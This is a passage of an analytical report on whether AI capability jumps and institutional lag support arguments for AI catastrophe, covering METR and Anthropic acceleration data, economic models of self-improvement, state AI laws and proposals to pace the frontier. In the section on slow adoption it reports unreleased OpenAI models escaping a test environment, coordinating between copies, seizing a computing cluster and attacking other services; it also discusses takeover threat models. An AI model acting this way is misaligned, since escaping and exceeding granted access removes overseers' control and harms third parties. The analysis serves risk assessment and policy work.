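We can avoid the error by replacing the shared word with the specific claim each argument makes, then asking what evidence would refute that claim. Some premises still overlap. If AI stalled well short of doing most skilled human work, this would count heavily against AI takeover, seizure of power and gradual disempowerment, but it would not affect the argument for abrupt collapse and might not prevent a biological attack. The arguments group differently on whether a catastrophe would be permanent. Evidence that societies can rebuild after enormous losses bears mainly on destruction by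 a small group and abrupt collapse, while evidence that people can take power back from those who hold it bears on the other three.

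## Testing the premise of a large jump in capability

Arguments about whether AI will make a large jump in capability often mix up three claims. The first is that AI keeps improving. The second is that it becomes capable enough for a given route to catastrophe. The third is that it reaches that point suddenly, through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems with little human input.

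The second claim matters most because every route except abrupt collapse depends on it. No route depends on the third, since continued improvement matters only until AI reaches the relevant level. A model that can already guide someone through making a pathogen doesn't have to improve to be dangerous in that person's hands.

Some versions of the arguments do rely on the third claim. Yudkowsky and Soares's assumption that there will be no usable warning is easier to believe if AI goes from assistant to superintelligence in a few months. A sudden leap would also help explain how one company could get far enough ahead of its rivals to seize power. Showing that AI won't improve itself explosively would answer these versions, but the others would be about as strong as before.

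### The pace of progress in 2026

AI is still improving. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 158.6 seven months later. Another measure is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports four minutes for its best model of March 2024 and 12 hours for its best model two years later. The 12-hour figure is uncertain. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in the test.

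AI models have quickly overcome apparent limits in mathematics. In 2022, critics could point out that GPT-3 failed to add one trophy to two trophies. By autumn 2026, according to the blogger Scott Alexander, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow.

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from inside the AI companies. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and the typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

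Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

Here the goal was fixed in advance, and choosing goals is harder. To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked its models for a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion of November 2025's best model to the human choice 51% of the time, and that of April 2026's best model 64% of the time. But this sample favours AI, because it includes only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the separate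 Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic has also had Claude agents run a research project on an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

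An outside test gave much weaker results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The two best AI models gained only about 1% and 1.5%, while each 1% gained by people had cost roughly $2,500 in working time. Part of the reason may be that volunteers had already found the easy improvements.

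### Twice as fast, but why?

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main result, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) had not caused this. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

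The public has to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

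Anthropic's staff think AI helps them far more than this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In one of its own trials in early 2025, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. METR (2026) estimated that AI saved some of the same developers 18% of their time in a later trial, though the interval included a small slowdown. It also warned that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

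Even if each person became 12 times as productive, the company wouldn't become 12 times as fast. If coding takes up half of a project and becomes instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck.

Researchers disagree about how much of the individual gain carries over to overall progress. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that eight times as much code implies that researchers get more than twice as much done, provided the code is as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic had estimated that AI would have to help its staff roughly ten times as much as it did to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this, arguing that a 40-fold acceleration of researchers' work would much more than double progress. METR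 later found that progress had roughly doubled while even the staff's own estimates of their acceleration stayed far below 40-fold, which fits Redwood's view better.

OpenAI has also sped up, but it credits this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) contains several years of measurements of how well its models predict the next piece of text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The scores began to fall much more steeply in 2026.

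These scores are an incomplete guide to progress in AI. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, which the scores don't measure.

Epoch AI dates the acceleration it finds to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But one of its four metrics, based on a test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, shows steady progress throughout.

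### When research speeds up research

The disagreement about recursive self-improvement is over which of two opposing effects is stronger. Each improvement in AI makes research faster, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work.

- Speeding up: each generation doubles the speed of research, while the next takes 1.5 times as much work. The second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, the third just under 7 and the fourth about 5. If this pattern never changed, an endless series of generations would fit into four years.
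- Fading: each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast, while the next takes twice as much work. The second takes 12 × 2 ÷ 1.5 = 16 months, the third about 21 and the fourth about 28.

AI helps a great deal in the second case too. Without it, the second generation would have taken 24 months and the third 48. So evidence that AI speeds up research isn't enough to show that progress will keep accelerating, because we also need to know how fast the work is getting harder.

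*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) measures the balance with a "reproduction number" similar to the one used for epidemics. Each gain produces a larger one in the next cycle if the number is above 1, and the gains shrink if it is below 1. A company can speed up by spending more on computers and staff without changing this number, so rapid progress doesn't prove that AI improvement is self-sustaining. The number can also be above 1 for some time before the acceleration becomes visible. Because companies learn from one another, the industry as a whole could be above 1 even if every company on its own were below it, and METR's study of one company can't rule that out.

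Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a similar condition. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Progress in efficiency accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if

s + (r × c) > 1

When algorithms become 1% more efficient, the flow of new improvements changes by s percent, leaving aside any help from AI, and AI becomes c percent more capable. Each 1% increase in AI capability raises the flow by r percent, so the total effect is s + rc. If this total is above 1, the flow of improvements grows faster than the stock, so the growth rate rises. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, s alone is well below 1, so any acceleration has to come from AI's help.

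By their rough calculation, the condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. Over the 8.6 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro, research would become about twice as productive at 9% a point and more than three times as productive at 15%.

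In a METR note from July 2026, two researchers stress that the estimates are a very loose first draft and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's November finding doesn't settle whether such an acceleration will happen, because a company could double its pace once by adopting coding agents and then stay at the new pace.

An acceleration could also stop. If software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. AI may also be better at improving some parts of training than others, and the parts it improves least would then limit overall progress. But a short burst could still be enough for a catastrophe if AI becomes capable of takeover before growth fades.

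### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that ideas in AI research are becoming harder to find. As Noah Smith summarises their argument on his blog Noahpinion, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. Their model of recursive self-improvement suggests that ideas are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion in capability less likely.

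In a guest post on the same blog in September 2026, the technologist Ramez Naam agreed about diminishing returns and added that faster progress would take exponentially more computing power and money. He also argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than in benchmarks, and that the gap is growing.

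METR's report is strong evidence against Naam's claim that nothing has accelerated. But it doesn't undermine his point about short tasks, because METR found that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant and couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

Smith also quotes the main reply to the argument about diminishing returns, which comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, in which AI went from incompetent to superhuman within a few years. In both fields, he argues, AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and people have missed many easy results. He calculates that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, without ever stopping, would do about 50 times as much work each week.

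The comparison with mathematics is weakest where research requires experiments. Mathematicians can prove theorems without a laboratory, but many ideas for training AI have to be tested on expensive computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If experiments have to wait for computers, 50 times as much thinking won't produce 50 times as much progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate how far extra thinking can make up for scarce computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

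Diminishing returns are therefore real, but nobody has shown that they outweigh the help from AI. Even if they do, progress would slow rather than stop, and it could still reach the same levels later.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea that there is a scale for AI to climb. In an open letter in autumn 2026, he argued that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, an intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. (He also doubts that AI would want to dominate anyone, which is a separate objection.)

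Alexander, in an open reply to Pinker, tries to avoid the philosophical question. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument requires only that later models keep improving until they exceed people. Similarly, a cruise ship is bigger than a person, even though "bigger" is unclear in borderline cases. He adds that the models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, and he cites a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI benchmark scores. He accepts that AI's abilities are uneven, but expects it to keep improving until it surpasses people even at the things it does relatively badly.

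Alexander is more persuasive on this point. His side of the argument requires only that many abilities improve together, as they have so far, even if intelligence isn't a single thing. That pattern could weaken, however. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI may improve fastest at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as code and proofs, and more slowly at management or diplomacy. This would count most against gradual disempowerment, which requires the widest range of abilities, and least against destruction by a small group, which requires only one.

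Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss, and AI's success in mathematics doesn't refute it. Anthropic itself accepts that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. The same limit would slow anyone developing a new pathogen, because they would have to make and test it. It would slow hacking much less, because an attacker can see immediately whether an attack has worked.

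A further objection is that intelligence alone doesn't bring power. Brilliant people rarely rule countries, and an AI system without money, allies or machinery can't do much with a plan. This weakens the argument that AI will dominate humanity simply because it is smarter, but leaves the other routes to catastrophe largely unaffected. People may give AI money and machinery because it is useful, as companies already give it access to their code. In the misuse argument, a powerful person supplies whatever the AI lacks, and gradual disempowerment consists largely of people handing over their roles to AI.

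### Would an explosion make much difference?

Smith argued in November 2026 that the debate about an intelligence explosion may not be very useful, even though an explosion would be extremely important. He thinks that if one is possible, it will happen, because nobody could stop AI progress completely. Slowing progress by half, as advocates of "pacing the frontier" might hope to do, would only postpone it, for example from 2032 to 2037.

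He also doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than the present rate of progress, or even easy to tell apart from it. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple sums to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody calls that an explosion. Even at this pace, he expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. Smooth progress in AI could also have sudden effects, because new technologies tend to change an industry abruptly once they become useful enough to adopt, as electricity did in factories.

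Smith's second argument is the stronger one, and it supports the view that the routes to catastrophe need a certain level of capability rather than an explosion. His first argument treats a five-year delay as nearly worthless, which is true only if people wouldn't use the time to prepare. An explosion would also shorten the time between the first signs of trouble and AI that nobody can control, which matters a great deal for AI takeover even if it matters little for gradual disempowerment.

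### What a plateau would rule out

Many people who doubt the danger expect AI to stop improving, which the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call a "technical plateau". Anthropic thinks this is unlikely but says it could happen if, for example, more computing power and data don't give AI the judgement that separates great researchers from competent ones, or if the world runs short of chips and electricity. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the following 12 months, but it changed its mind about them several times during the study and wasn't confident in this conclusion.

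What a plateau would rule out depends on the level of capability at which it occurs. The table compares a halt at the level of late 2026, a halt slightly above it, and slow continued progress. "Slightly above" means that AI can do most skilled computer work without help but remains weaker than people at physical work and some kinds of judgement.

| Route | Halt at the level of late 2026 | Halt slightly above it | Slow continued progress |
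|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Much less likely, unless people hand AI a great deal of power | Possible through huge numbers of capable systems | Still possible, with more time to notice trouble |
| Destruction by a small group | Mass death still possible, extinction much less likely | Depends on whether AI can help to create new kinds of organism | Still possible |
| Seizure of power | Less likely, because rulers still need many people | More likely within one country than across the world | Still possible, though rivals have longer to catch up |
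| Abrupt collapse | Still possible | Still possible | Still possible |
| Gradual disempowerment | Unlikely in full, because AI can't do nearly all human work | Possible in part | Still possible in full |

A halt at the level of late 2026 would therefore do the most to reduce the risks of AI takeover and gradual disempowerment. The economy would keep changing, because most organisations haven't yet made full use of existing AI. Anthropic expects that a company of 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000 even with current models. Many people could lose their jobs, but the economy would still need human labour.

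The middle column is hardest to fill in, because nobody knows how much danger lies just above the present level. OpenAI says it was not at all clear beforehand that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity would appear at the scores where they did. It expects more such abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. A plateau that comes slightly too late might therefore rule out very little of that danger.

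Slow progress offers the least protection against catastrophe, because AI could still reach every level of capability that fast progress would bring. Only the kinds of catastrophe that depend on surprise become much less likely.

### Levels that AI may already have passed

If AI capabilities stopped improving, any danger that already exists would remain. Current capabilities are also higher than they appear from outside AI companies, because the most capable models are not public. According to The Indian Express, METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026.

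AI has most clearly passed a dangerous level in hacking. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an effort to secure important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the main difficulty is now fixing flaws quickly enough rather than finding them. An attacker with an equally capable model could look for the same flaws and use them to start the kind of failure involved in abrupt collapse, though whether the failure would spread depends on how the affected systems are connected.

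Biology is less certain. Amodei already thought that the models of early 2026 were close to being able to help a non-biologist make a biological weapon. If Anthropic's models then improved at the rate METR measured, it would be unwise to assume that they still can't. Creating something like mirror life would require much greater capability, and there is no comparable sign that AI has reached that level.

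The evidence suggests that AI isn't yet capable enough for AI takeover or gradual disempowerment. A system that can't make major contributions to its own training without people is unlikely to outmanoeuvre humanity by ability alone, and the economy still depends on human work. Seizure of power is harder to judge, because a ruler needs less capable AI to repress a population than to conquer other states. Anthropic associates surveillance of whole populations with the next stage of progress, in which AI does most of the research and people still choose its direction. It thinks we are probably heading into that stage now.

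## Testing the premise that AI outpaces institutions

People who warn that AI moves too fast for institutions may have any of four speeds in mind:

- Capability growth: how fast the best AI systems improve.
- Adoption: how fast people, companies and governments put AI to use.
- Unfolding: how fast an attack or failure runs its course once it has started.
- Response: how fast laws, institutions and safety practice change.

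Response lag depends only on capability growth and response, not on adoption or unfolding. A country with badly outdated laws may be in little danger from a technology that hardly anyone uses. An attack that lasts an hour may leave no time to react, even in a country with excellent laws.

| Route | Capability growth | Adoption | Unfolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Matters a lot: developers have less time to test each system | Matters little: a system can act from inside the company that built it | Matters a lot: people have to notice and stop it in time |
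| Destruction by a small group | Matters a lot: defenders have less time to prepare | Matters little: one group needs only one model | Matters a lot: a disease may spread before treatments exist |
| Seizure of power | Matters a lot: a sudden lead can surprise opponents | Matters mainly in armies, police forces and government offices | Matters a lot: the new ruler may be secure before anyone can organise |
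| Abrupt collapse | Matters little: mediocre AI is enough | Matters a lot: societies have to depend on AI first | Matters a lot: failures may spread before engineers isolate them |
| Gradual disempowerment | Matters somewhat: it affects how soon AI can replace people | Matters a lot: people lose influence only as AI replaces them | Matters little: the process takes years |

A fast response would help against all five, but the people who have to respond differ. For AI takeover they include the security staff of AI companies, and for gradual disempowerment they include legislators.

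### Amodei's case for the premise

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. In four years, he wrote, AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. He worried that the steps policymakers were beginning to take were at least a year behind the technology.

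Slow legislatures are only part of Amodei's explanation. Until recently, AI looked to most policymakers like another consumer app, so few saw a reason to prepare. Even willing lawmakers would have struggled to write good rules, because people can't easily foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. Amodei says Anthropic has had this problem with its voluntary safety policy. With a rigid list of requirements, a company can end up putting 95% of its compliance effort into things that hardly matter, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. Laws are harder to rewrite than company policies.

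Some of the lag was therefore deliberate. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, expecting to use what the public learned to design stricter rules later. By June 2026 Amodei thought that time had come. He proposed compulsory outside testing of the largest models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research). His proposal would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

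A faster response doesn't always mean stricter rules. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process, and he fears that AI will produce far more candidates than the agencies can handle. If one of those drugs treated an engineered disease, the delay would also be a response lag, and the remedy would be to approve the drug sooner.

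His evidence that AI improves quickly is much better than his evidence that institutions can't keep up, which is mostly the well-known slowness of Congress. The recent record of American states allows a closer test of the second claim.

### Three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The law requires large developers of frontier AI, the most advanced models, to publish their safety frameworks, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act followed on December 19, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

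| Law | Signed | Duties begin | Delay after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 19, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | 12 months |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027 for disclosure and whistleblower rules; January 1, 2028 for safety frameworks and audits | 6 months; 18 months |

The table understates the delay in New York. As MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, legislators passed the bill in June 2025, and the governor had until the end of the year to act on it. She signed it only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments, which brought the law closer to California's. The law will first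 apply about a year and a half after the legislature's vote.

The longest delay in Illinois was deliberate. Lawmakers moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 while amending the bill, according to the local radio station Rewind 93.5. Skadden notes that the later date gives companies time to build compliance programmes. Auditors also need time to learn how to audit a frontier model, since no state has required such audits before.

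States have legislated faster by copying one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three laws use almost the same definitions and thresholds, and that they amount to a national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states. The United States therefore got something close to a national transparency rule in a little over nine months, without Congress. California's law also directs a state agency to recommend updates every year, which should help keep it from falling too far behind.

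These laws address only some of the routes to catastrophe. All three define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, certain crimes that the AI commits without supervision, or a model that escapes human control. This definition covers much of AI takeover and destruction by a small group. It doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, which involves no single incident, so even prompt enforcement by the states wouldn't address it. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which leaves out some ways of seizing power.

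### Eighteen months in doublings

We can express a delay as the amount of AI progress that fits into it. If some measure of AI doubles every D months and a law takes L months to apply, then by the time the law applies, the measure has grown by a factor of

2^(L ÷ D)

In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn found that AI's efficiency at choosing experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Illinois signed its law in July 2026, and audits begin about 18 months later. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, it would double six times, or grow 64-fold, between the signing and the start of audits.

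The result depends heavily on the doubling time used. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the length of task its models can reliably complete doubles roughly every four months. That gives four and a half doublings in 18 months, or about 23-fold growth. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, use a doubling time of seven months for the length of software engineering tasks, which gives about sixfold growth over the same period.

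Any of these trends could speed up or stop, so the figures are not forecasts. They also measure different things. AI does not become 64 times as dangerous when it can choose experiments 64 times as efficiently, because it may cross a dangerous threshold after one doubling or still be short of it after ten doublings.

Under the law, auditors in 2028 will look at how developers manage whatever models they have by then, including any built after July 2026. The fixed numbers are most likely to become outdated, such as the threshold of 10^26 training operations (individual calculations) above which the laws apply to a model. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build equally capable models with fewer operations, and eventually a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

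The calculation does show how much a delay of a few months can matter when progress is fast. If Illinois had started its audits after nine months, the growth at a three-month doubling time would have been 8-fold instead of 64-fold. Slowing AI so that it doubled every six months would have had the same effect, because the growth depends only on the ratio of L to D. People can therefore reduce the response lag by making institutions faster or AI slower.

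### The argument from slow adoption

The best-known case against the premise is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. In their view, a new AI method has to become a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rebuild their work around it. Each step takes time, and better models speed up only the first. Factories, for example, got little benefit from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work.

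Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption of AI is slowest where mistakes do the most harm, because people there demand evidence that a system is reliable. One of their examples is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests, but it missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. They also distinguish trying AI from relying on it. In a 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but this use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours.

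If adoption takes decades, society has time to write laws, retrain workers and learn from accidents. Critics replied that chatbots had spread faster than almost any earlier technology. In a September 2025 guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor answered that signing up for a chatbot isn't the same as changing how one works. They added that "normal" doesn't mean minor or predictable, since electricity and the internet were neither.

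Two months later, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has automated research quickly leading to superintelligence. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it reached a strong form of AGI, that such a system would not be normal if it arrived in the near future, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. The argument from slow adoption therefore applies only up to a certain level of capability, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be much further away than their critics do.

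Software is a demanding test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because programmers took up AI early and can use it without waiting for new buildings or machines. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check the work and put it into use, which is the sort of bottleneck Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

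Even so, a 30% rise in releases is large. Slow adoption gives a legislature more time, but one that works at its usual pace could still fall behind an economy in which output rises that much. The study also covers only one industry, probably one of the quickest to change.

### Where slow adoption helps

Slow adoption is most reassuring about gradual disempowerment. People lose their bargaining power only as firms and governments actually replace them, so a gap between what AI can do and what organisations use it for leaves time for a political response. Amodei's suggestions for that time include better statistics on job losses, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay someone loses when they have to take a lower-paid job. Governments could introduce these policies over several years and correct them as evidence came in, but if replacement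 happened in two years, they would have to get the policies nearly right at the first attempt.

It also helps against abrupt collapse, since a hospital that hasn't yet handed its work to AI can't lose that work when AI fails.

Slow adoption does little to prevent AI takeover. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment. Fist and Khan describe how separate copies found ways to communicate, exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages and shared methods of breaking out. They then took control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters and used it to attack other companies' services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. None of this required customers to adopt the models. Fist and Khan also observe that AI companies seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, so the most dangerous period may come before adoption begins.

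Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people won't give a system much power until it has proved itself in less important work. This sensibly describes how a bank or a hospital behaves, but it doesn't cover systems that gain access nobody has given them, as OpenAI's models did.

The incident did little damage, and a more cautious company might have prevented it, but its speed still bears on whether AI outpaces institutions. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*, the models pursued their targets for four days before people detected and contained them. Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reports on that schedule would help officials prevent the next incident, but most of this one could have been over before they read about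 it.

A small group with one capable model doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. Slow adoption may even favour attackers, because a terrorist needs nobody's approval to start using AI, while a hospital or water company may spend years deciding whether to use it for defence.

Seizure of power falls in between. A ruler needs AI in the army, the police and the offices that run the state, and can order them to adopt it. Amodei worries especially about surveillance, because American agencies can already buy personal data from private companies, and existing law wasn't written for AI that could use that data to work out intimate details of every citizen's life. A government could adopt AI for surveillance before the law addressed that use, even if most private companies were still hesitating to adopt AI.

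### How fast governments can move

Governments can act within days if they already have the legal power. Goldstein reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, without specifying its national security concerns. Fortune (2026) reports that the company suspended both models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials found it had similar capabilities.

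This is strong evidence against the idea that governments are always too slow. But the speed came from export controls, which are designed to keep technology away from foreigners, not to check whether a model is safe for its own developer to run.

The federal government also produced a testing framework quickly, though it is voluntary. President Trump ordered it on June 2, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials finished it by their deadline, about two months later. They wouldn't reveal what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, so outsiders couldn't judge its quality.

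The July incident brought a quick reaction too. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published an open letter about a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident. In September, Amodei called for slower progress, giving the incident and the speed at which AI was starting to improve itself as his two main reasons. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

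Congress had passed nothing comparable. That September, The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* described Congress as unsure what role to play. On Shapira's podcast, the journalist Robert Wright guessed that neither the accord nor a new federal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic would be very substantial.

Warnings have therefore led to action within weeks, most of it voluntary. Companies can adopt voluntary measures quickly because nobody has to pass a law, but they can abandon them just as quickly. A promise to improve security may be enough to prevent a repeat of the July incident, but it is much weaker protection if keeping it means letting a competitor get ahead.

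### Pacing the frontier

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. They want the ability to slow down if necessary but, as The Decoder points out, they don't call for a pause.

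Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and said that companies should slow down now. His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some kinds of agreement would be legally difficult without government support.
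3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't plan attacks or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good answer to Smith's suggestion that a delay would merely postpone the same danger, but only if researchers use the time as Amodei hopes, which a slowdown can't ensure.

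Fist and Khan propose a narrower version. If pacing becomes necessary, they would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm, and move staff and computing power out of that research and into safety research, defences and useful applications. The riskiest capabilities would then grow more slowly while society prepared faster, which would reduce the lag.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published two months after Amodei's first essay, outlines legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

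### Who would have to agree

The usual reply is that no company or country can slow down alone without falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies would both be safer if both slowed down, but if only one does, the other takes the lead. Each company is better off continuing, whether or not its rival slows down. Both therefore continue and end up worse off than if they had agreed to slow down.

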